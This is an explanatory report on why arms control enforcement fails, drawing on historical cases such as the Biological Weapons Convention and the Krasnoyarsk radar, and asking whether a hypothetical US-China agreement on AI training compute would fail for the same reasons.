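# Why arms control enforcement fails, and whether an AI agreement would fail for the same reasons

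## What it takes to enforce an arms control agreement

Arms control agreements are promises between states to limit how many weapons they hold, which kinds they develop, or where they test them. No higher authority can make a state keep its promise, so when one cheats, the others have to decide how to respond, alone or through bodies they have set up together. Governments have begun to discuss international rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the negotiators will face the same problem.

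The American strategist Fred Iklé gave the best-known statement of this difficulty in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the great powers were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mostly about how to detect secret tests. Iklé argued that even if inspectors became very good at catching violations, a government could still choose to cheat if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes this passage and asks how well it had held up after forty years. On Iklé's account, violators are deterred by the response they expect, and detection matters because no response can come without it.

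*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, lists four possible kinds of consequence of a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go beyond restoration. Iklé expected little from world opinion because, as he wrote in his 1961 article, "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that sanctions would last, since the injured state might value other long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that had already happened.

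The argument rests mainly on the difference between restorative and punitive measures. A restorative measure returns the injured party to the position it would have had without the agreement. If one side tests a bomb in secret and the other resumes its own tests, that response is restorative, and the cheater has lost very little by trying. Iklé summarized the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé had in mind a large and lasting military build-up by the injured side, which would cost that side money and risk a faster arms race. He thought governments had to show beforehand that they would accept both the expense and the risk.

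A simple calculation, based on Iklé's argument but not his own, shows how much deterrence depends on the response to a violation. Suppose a state gains G if it gets away with a violation, the other parties detect violations with probability p, and they respond to a detected violation with probability r. If the response only cancels the gain, the expected value of cheating is (1 − pr) × G, which is never negative, however good the inspectors are. If the response also leaves the violator worse off by L, cheating has a negative expected value only when pr × L exceeds (1 − pr) × G. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.3, L has to be more than about 2.7 times G. Perfect detection would reduce that multiple only to about 2.3, while doubling r and leaving p at 0.9 would reduce it to about 0.85.

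This leaves out a good deal, including what the secret programme costs and what a violator gains before anyone reacts. It also assumes that states decide by weighing gains against losses. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) describes a rival school of thought in which states comply because they care about their reputation and the international system, and because their own officials have come to believe in the rules. That may well be the better account of most states, since, as Dunworth notes, the vast majority pose no security risk to these treaties. Iklé's reasoning is about the few that would cheat if they expected to gain from it.

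### From monitoring to exit

Monitoring means gathering data on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and verification means judging from that data whether the party is complying. The difference mattered in the test ban talks. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

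Enforcement is what other parties do to end, remedy or penalize a violation they have found. Dunworth uses the word more broadly, to include measures as mild as technical help for states struggling to comply. The narrower meaning fits Iklé's question better, because his question concerns the toughest measures.

Enforcement in this sense depends on a chain of steps, and different bodies perform them.

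| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Define the violation | The negotiating states, in the treaty text; afterwards the parties, in commissions and review conferences |
| Detect and prove it | International inspectors; national intelligence agencies, with satellites and other means of their own |
| Attribute it to a state | Inspectors, where their mandate allows; otherwise individual governments |
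| Reach a finding | The governing body of the treaty's agency; in a two-party treaty, each government for itself |
| Respond | Individual states; treaty bodies, by withdrawing privileges; the UN Security Council, by imposing sanctions |
| Sustain the response | The states that apply the sanctions, and the Security Council where it ordered them |
| Deal with exit | The remaining parties, and sometimes the Security Council |

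Two-party treaties handle disputes mainly through a joint commission. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, alongside their first limits on strategic weapons, and a similar body for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty). Each side could raise a complaint there and hear an explanation. Neither could outvote the other, so any dispute they couldn't resolve through discussion went back to the two governments.

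Treaties with many members have standing agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, mainly to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Its inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors from 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, the agency's statute requires it to report the breach to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Executive Council considers cases, and the conference of all members can suspend a state's rights under the convention or take a grave case to the United Nations. In both agencies, technical staff gather the facts and governments vote on whether they show a violation.

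The Security Council is the highest level of enforcement because only it can order every state to apply sanctions. Dunworth observes that the Council would probably have authority over a serious violation that threatened international peace, even if the treaty never mentioned the Council. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

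Courts play almost no part. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows parties to take a dispute over its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but only by mutual consent, and no party had done so by 2019. That leaves action by individual states. Under international law, an injured state may take countermeasures, acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach. In 1978, for instance, a tribunal held that the United States had been entitled to stop French planes from landing in a dispute over an air services agreement. Dunworth thinks it is unsettled how far this right extends to arms control, and expects countermeasures to be politically difficult without credible, independent confirmation of the breach. An injured party may also leave the treaty, as the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019.

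Five causes of failure recur in the history of these arrangements, and each belongs mainly to one step:

- Ambiguous evidence does its damage at the stage of proof, where the same data fit both a violation and an innocent explanation.
- Great-power protection blocks the finding, when a patron (a powerful state that shields another) uses its vote or its influence to prevent a judgement or to empty it of consequences.
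- Competing diplomatic priorities weaken the response, because the states that could punish the violator want something else from it.
- Enforcement fatigue wears down a response that has already begun, as the states bearing its cost lose the will to go on.
- Exit as the only available response is a failure of the last step, where the injured party has no option between complaining and leaving, and leaving frees the violator from the limits as well.

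Iklé had foreseen the third and fourth of these in 1961. Comparative studies of failure try to separate the causes, which is hard because they contribute to one another. Roberts remarks that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute Washington's evidence than to support penalties, so an apparent problem of proof may really be reluctance to act. Vague definitions and uncertain attribution also tend to lead to disputes about evidence later.

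Roberts also argues that enforcement has become easier in some ways and harder in others since Iklé wrote. States have built specialised agencies that Iklé did not anticipate. But a test ban drew a fairly clear line between testing and not testing, whereas later treaties on chemical and biological weapons permit defensive work, forbid offensive work, and cover privately owned plants. Treaties with many members are also harder to enforce because a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

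### A reference agreement for AI

No AI treaty exists on which to test these causes, so this report uses a hypothetical one. Daley describes an agreement between the United States and China on training AI models. Each state could carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement only if it declared the run in advance and let the other side monitor it.

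Each of the two states would legally require its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The states would jointly govern a technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it would request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

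The agreement gives both sides warning but does not limit what either may build. Daley calls this weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful. He says it requires both governments to expect development to continue, and neither to believe that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the state in front would have no reason to accept monitoring. A real agreement would also need to include other countries that host the relevant chips. Daley worries most that closer monitoring may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves more doubt.

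With only two parties, the later steps would resemble those of the Cold War commissions more than those of the IAEA. The secretariat could report a discrepancy, but because the two states would control it jointly, neither could count on it to declare a violation over the other's objection. Nor could they rely on the Security Council, where both hold a veto. Declaring a violation and responding to it would therefore depend on what Washington and Beijing were each willing to do.

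The agreement measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for large language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion word fragments of training data would therefore require about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take roughly 9,500 years on a single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, or about three months on 40,000 such chips.

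Compute appeals to treaty designers because tens of thousands of chips occupy buildings and draw a great deal of power. Daley notes that data centres and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to log how they are used. Chips might one day provide cryptographic evidence of how their owner had used them, without disclosing the training process. Algorithms, data and skilled staff matter as much to the finished model but are much harder for an outsider to observe. Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with a smaller training run, so any fixed compute threshold will catch less over time.

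### AI diplomacy in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

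The U.S. and Chinese governments use different terms for what the channel covers. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents". The two terms probably mean the same thing, but a treaty would need to say so. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

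The first step in enforcing an arms control agreement is to define a violation, and the United States and China have not yet done this for their understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on a role for humans in military uses of AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), gave the commitment two different scopes in one sentence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first would cover a routine logistics decision. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

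Trump also told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The Shenzhen agenda also included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, Chinese purchases of American crops, and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. A government considering a future complaint about an undeclared training run would have to weigh it against other interests like these.

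The broadest current proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November. Britain hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Krasodomski (2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*) thinks Britain can use its presidency to lead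 on such guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami.

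## How to identify the cause when enforcement fails

When a violator goes unpunished, the governments involved usually disagree about why. Those that voted against penalties point to weak evidence, and those that proposed them blame the vote. Both may be partly right, because most failed cases have several of the five causes. It matters which cause decided the outcome, because fixing a different one achieves little. For example, better inspections won't help if a patron was going to veto the finding anyway.

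An analyst can look for the cause by asking where enforcement first failed, which cause fits how governments behaved at that step, and whether the outcome would have been different without that cause.

Identifying the first step that failed prevents people from blaming one institution for another's failure. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) treats detection and enforcement as separate tasks. Peh and Park argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the IAEA did their job in North Korea by exposing the violations, and that other bodies were responsible for acting on them. They therefore reject the common criticism that North Korea's bomb proves the treaty failed. In Iraq before 1991, by contrast, detection failed because the inspectors missed a secret weapons programme.

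The first visible failure may still not be the underlying cause, because a dispute over evidence can hide the reluctance to act that Roberts described. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges* attributes countries' unwillingness to admit violations to a collective action problem. Many states benefit when a treaty is enforced, but the burden falls on the few that enforce it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Observers can distinguish reluctance from a real dispute over evidence by watching whether governments change position when the evidence improves.

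| Cause | Observable sign | Would the outcome have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | States with no stake in the case disagree, and new data change their views | Would clearer data have moved enough votes? |
| Great-power protection | The patron opposes a finding or an inquiry, however strong the evidence becomes | Would the finding have passed, and led to action, without the patron? |
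| Competing priorities | States accept the finding, then delay or soften the response while seeking something else from the violator | Would they have acted if they had wanted nothing from it? |
| Enforcement fatigue | Exemptions and evasion grow although the violator's conduct has not improved | Would the violator have given way if the pressure had lasted? |
| Exit as the only response | The injured party complains for years, takes no intermediate measure, then leaves | Would a smaller penalty, available earlier, have worked? |

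The last column is the hardest to fill in because nobody can rerun the case. An analyst can look for a similar case in which the suspected cause was absent, or follow one long case and check whether the violator's behaviour changed when the suspected cause changed. Sometimes two causes were each enough to produce the failure. For example, the evidence may have been too weak to persuade anyone, while a patron would have blocked a finding based on even strong evidence. Removing only one of these causes would not have prevented the failure, so the analyst has to name both.

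Suppose, under the US-China reference agreement, that the secretariat finds a Chinese data centre drawing enough power for a large training run, though none was declared. China says the chips were running finished models for customers. The United States protests, then drops the matter. If American inspectors obtained managed access and still could not tell what the chips were doing, enforcement failed for lack of evidence. But if the United States never asked for access because it was a week from signing a trade deal, the cause was competing priorities, and the evidence stayed ambiguous because nobody wanted to improve it.

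### What comparisons of past cases have found

In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) asked the same 12 questions about four historical cases, including what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement willingly, how easily it could hide the breach, how many states responded and what they did, and whether the two sides had equal stakes. They chose cases in which the violation was undisputed and lasted for years, so that they could follow how the violator and enforcers adjusted to each other.

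The cases were Germany's evasion of the Versailles disarmament clauses (1919–35), a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1983–93), Iraq's defiance of Security Council disarmament resolutions (1991–2003), and North Korea's nuclear violations (1992–2009). Fear of the consequences prevented none of these violations. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully, when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. Germany's unresolved violations helped bring on the Second World War, the Iraqi case was settled by war, and the North Korean case was still open when Koch and colleagues wrote.

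Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may have mattered most. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared far more about keeping what the agreement forbade than the enforcers cared about taking it away. This imbalance probably underlies two of the five causes. States with little at stake are quick to put other interests first, and if they do act, they tire sooner.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Koch and colleagues infer how much the enforcers cared partly from how firmly they acted, but how much they cared is supposed to help explain how firmly they acted. A better test would use evidence from before the response, such as internal papers or military spending. Four cases are also too few for 12 questions. The radar dispute differed from the others in several ways: it had only two parties, the violator had joined the treaty willingly, the breach was visible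 by satellite, Washington cared as much as Moscow did, and a new Soviet leader wanted better relations with the West. Koch and colleagues conclude that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce, but any of the other differences could also explain the result. They also note that a two-party deal with North Korea collapsed.

The record of the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons includes a wider range of incidents, some of them minor. Comparing these incidents shows that the response also depends on how large the violation is and who committed it. States followed the treaty's procedure when the violation was large, but when it was small, as with South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments, they consulted and cooperated with the violator whatever the treaty prescribed. Permanent members of the Security Council and their allies have been practically immune to punishment.

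A state can follow a treaty's complaint procedure without any penalty being imposed. The biological weapons treaty lets a state take a complaint to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, which ran a vast secret programme in breach of that treaty, had a veto there. It can also be hard to tell whether a state escaped punishment because its breach was minor or because it was powerful. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and other members may have been lenient for either reason. Libya, a much less powerful state, missed the same deadline and also escaped punishment, which suggests that the scale of a breach matters regardless of who commits it.

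### Whether treaties need penalties

These patterns bear on an older dispute about whether penalties matter much. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) set out what became known as the managerial view. Its starting assumption is that states tend to keep their agreements, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, reopening a settled policy takes time and effort, and officials are used to following rules. Chayes and Chayes think that deliberate cheating is rare, and that states usually fall short because the treaty's text was ambiguous, they lacked the money or skill to comply, or the required changes needed more time.

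Chayes and Chayes compare these reasons to defences in court. If the other parties accept the explanation, there was strictly speaking no violation. In the 1970s, for instance, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although its first strategic arms agreement with Moscow barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The two sides settled the matter by writing a clearer rule into the next treaty. Chayes and Chayes argue that the best remedies are discussion, technical help and openness, and that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They allow for exceptions. Of the many violations Washington alleged against Moscow, they regard the Krasnoyarsk radar as the only one that was not open to reasonable argument.

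In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) present the enforcement school's view. They accept that compliance is generally good, but argue that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra whose rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent. A school board member counts the wrong notes, finds no more than in a rival district, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

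The depth of cooperation corresponds to the difficulty of the music. Depth is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need heavier penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation could benefit it. Deterrence does not depend on whether the punishment resembles the offence or matches the harm to the victim.

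In one model, two states each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods. With future gains discounted at about 5 per cent a period, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs assumed in the model, but the reason behind them is more general. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

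The arms control record gives this argument some support. The first strategic arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. There was more cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which required more of its parties. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth, and two American aircraft carriers were nearly 3,000 tons over their limit.

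Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the treaties at the end of the Cold War. The 1991 START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, and the INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, but neither treaty provided for penalties. They answer that these cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet system that no longer exists. This answer is more convincing for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty of 1987. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

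The managerial account explains the small violations of the weapons treaties well. States fell behind schedule or failed to report research, and talks generally resolved the problem. But these states had little to gain from violating, so their cases don't show that talks would work on a state with much to gain. The enforcement school better explains large violations such as Iraq's and Syria's, which were deliberate and continued despite consultation. Neither school explains why the permanent members of the Security Council and their allies are immune. Chayes and Chayes expect little punishment of any state. Downs and colleagues show how heavy a penalty has to be, but not who would impose it on a state with a veto. They suspect that enforcement is most effective when individual states act without the whole membership, which is the only option left against a state with a veto.

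A diagnosis should therefore also establish whether the violator was able to comply and how much it gained by not complying. The gain depends on what the agreement forbids. Under the reference agreement, a state may carry out any training run it declares, so it gains little beyond secrecy by hiding one. A cap on the size of runs would make cheating much more valuable and, by the enforcement school's reasoning, would require much heavier penalties.

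### Why there is no failure rate

The strategist Colin Gray took this reasoning further in his 1992 book *House of Cards*. According to his "arms control paradox", serious agreements are "achievable only between states who do not need them", because the rivalry that makes limits desirable also stops rivals from accepting them. Koch and colleagues think the paradox may explain their results. Downs and colleagues are less pessimistic, since they allow for deep agreements between rivals if the penalties are large enough.

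Researchers writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) view the record more favourably. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) concludes that treaties on weapons of mass destruction "largely work" and that outright violations are rare but deeply damaging. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) agrees that the treaty systems mostly function and have adapted to past crises. It adds that they struggle when the great powers are divided, and it calls enforcement a weak spot of the NPT.

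Counting compliant states cannot settle this disagreement, because Gray could accept that nearly every member of a treaty complies and reply that most of them never wanted the weapon. It is also unclear what to count. Chayes and Chayes think states generally comply, but say that nobody can verify this. They ask how Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should weigh against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

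Studies of known violations have the opposite bias. They leave out governments that wanted to cheat but decided against it, and those that cheated undetected. A hypothetical treaty has 100 members, ten of which are tempted to cheat. Fear of penalties stops seven. The other three cheat, and inspectors catch two, but neither is punished. A study of known violations would show two enforcement failures in two cases and no sign of deterrence, although the threat of penalties stopped seven of the ten governments that were tempted. A count of the whole membership would give a compliance rate of 98 per cent, but the rate would be the same if none of the other 98 had ever been tempted.

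Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be "a skewed sample". They reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare, and mention New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, as one that Washington had so far certified Russia was keeping. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published their study, now says that Russia violated that treaty too, for years before it expired. Even if unviolated agreements are rare, Koch and colleagues should count decisions to comply rather than treaties, because an agreement with 190 members counts as violated if one of them cheats. Case studies can show how enforcement fails, but we can't use them to estimate the probability that it will.

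### How the steps combine

An illustration with invented numbers shows why moderate weaknesses at several steps add up to a serious one. Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability 0.9. Once they have detected it, the parties reach a finding with probability 0.5, and once there is a finding, they impose a real penalty with probability 0.5. The chance that a violator pays is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225.

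If cheating brings a gain G and the penalty is a loss L, the violator expects a net gain of G − 0.225L. The penalty deters only if L is more than about 4.4 times G.

This assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when punished, knows the odds, and cares only about the average result. If the response also cancelled the gain, as in the calculation based on Iklé's argument, the penalty would need to be about 3.4 times the gain. Delay would raise the figure, because a penalty that arrives years later weighs less in the decision to cheat. Better detection again helps least. Perfect detection would lower the original multiple only to 4, while a certain finding, or a certain penalty after a finding, would halve the original multiple.

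Each probability is conditional on the step before, which matters when a single cause affects two steps. Suppose patrons protect half of all violators and block both the finding and the penalty, while the other half always face both once detected. Findings and penalties then each occur in half of the detected cases, but every finding leads to a penalty, so the chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.45. Multiplying the overall rates would give 0.225 again, which is too low. But 0.45 is an average that no individual violator faces. A penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter violators without a patron, whose chance of punishment is 0.9, but no penalty would deter those with a patron, because they are never punished.

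## Defining a violation when the technology has lawful uses

Enforcement starts with defining the violation, which negotiators can do in two ways. They can forbid a purpose, so that whether an activity is lawful depends on what the state means to do with the results. Or they can limit something that outsiders can measure, such as the number of missile launchers or the displacement of a warship, whatever the owner intends. A ban on a purpose covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, but it is harder to check than a measured limit because somebody has to judge intentions. States can design around a measured limit, though, and the quantity it measures may stop reflecting the danger that prompted it.

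The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, defines a violation by purpose. Article I forbids states to make or keep any germ or toxin if its kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article doesn't list specific organisms or set limits on amounts.

A fermenter, a tank in which microbes grow under controlled conditions, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out. Inspectors who found anthrax bacteria in one could not tell from that alone whether the owner had broken the treaty, because a defence laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The laboratory could easily justify a few grams but not several tonnes, yet Article I sets no threshold between them. During the Second World War the US Army built a plant at Vigo, Indiana, to make anthrax for bombs, and after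 the war Pfizer made antibiotics for animals there. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that even restrictions on breweries were considered in early efforts to control these weapons.

Treaties on other weapons mix the two methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but it adds lists of the most dangerous ones. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the first list, which includes the nerve agent sarin. An inspector who finds two tonnes of sarin can therefore establish a violation without determining its purpose. The IAEA's inspectors likewise account for plutonium by weight, and treat 8 kilograms as roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb.

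### The record of the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has no inspectorate, only a small support unit in Geneva. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also send a complaint and its evidence to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may open an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then enlarged its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, shared its site with a pesticide and fertiliser factory. By Alibek's account, the plant could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax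 agent in less than a year of wartime operation. No reading of Article I would allow that, so a more precise definition would have made little difference. The programme lasted for about two decades because the Soviet Union hid it and nobody had the right to inspect it.

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak.

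The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. They reported in *Science* in November 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

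This settled where the anthrax came from, but under a purpose test that is not enough to establish a violation, because a laboratory working on vaccines could lawfully hold a gram of anthrax and accidentally release it. The case against Moscow rested on Yeltsin's admission and on what defectors had revealed about the rest of the programme.

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. British and American teams went to former Biopreparat facilities, and Russian teams made return visits to the other two countries. The arrangement stalled in the mid-1990s because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

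Cuba made the first formal complaint under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from a State Department spray plane that had crossed the island in October 1996. Washington replied that the pilot had released only smoke, to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The pest was already spreading in the Caribbean, so it could have arrived by itself. The parties met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, who reported that they could reach no definite conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. They disagreed about what had happened, not about the definition of a violation, since dropping pests on a neighbour's crops would plainly break the convention. They had no inspectors to send. Revill and colleagues think governments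 use such consultations too little, because consultations with political support can establish common facts.

The 2022 dispute over Ukrainian laboratories was much more about what the work was for. The laboratories had received American money, and Russia alleged that they were doing weapons work. Ukraine and the United States said the money was for disease surveillance and for keeping dangerous pathogens secure. Russia first asked for consultations, which ended without agreement, and then took the case to the Security Council in the first complaint under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Few governments found the Russian evidence convincing, but the convention also had no inspectors who could have cleared Ukraine.

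Members had tried to fill this gap. In 1991 they asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to assess possible verification measures, partly by whether each could distinguish prohibited activities from permitted ones. Members then began negotiating a binding protocol with declarations and visits, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. Daley adds that quarrels over export controls hurt the talks, and that the physical nature of biotechnology made all of these disputes harder to settle.

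Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group that decides by consensus. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The chairman opened the ninth session, in August 2026, by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the draft, with objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. The United States also questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification.

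By the end of that session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, but no state has to stand by any part until all states accept the whole. The agreed portion is also more modest than the figure suggests, since on verification delegates were still drafting a list of topics that later discussions might cover. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warns that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The reports give the convention some credit because biological weapons have spread less widely than many commentators feared.

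### Two dimensions of dual use

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both lawful civilian uses and uses that an agreement forbids, yet most states accept nuclear inspectors. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, explain why by separating two properties that people usually treat as one.

They call the first property distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons and civilian products go through the same development process, where and how states deploy them, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. If the two uses look alike, a treaty needs more monitoring.

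The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much harm an inspection can do. An inspector in a plant that makes one specialized product learns about that product. If a technology is everywhere, inspectors may learn about other weapons, wartime production capacity or trade secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. When a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, a treaty needs close inspection, but that inspection would reveal too much for states to permit it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone.

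| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Spread through armed forces and industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Hard, because the same plants can enrich uranium for reactors and bombs | Low in both | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Chemical | Hard, because weapons and ordinary products share ingredients and equipment | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Inspections, with protection for trade secrets |
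| Biological, since the 1950s | Hard, because vaccine and weapons work can use the same fermenters | High | A ban without inspections |
| AI | Hard, because the use depends on software | High and rising in both | No binding limits so far |

The nuclear talks of the 1960s fit this account. In 1967, West German officials feared that inspectors would steal secrets from the nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

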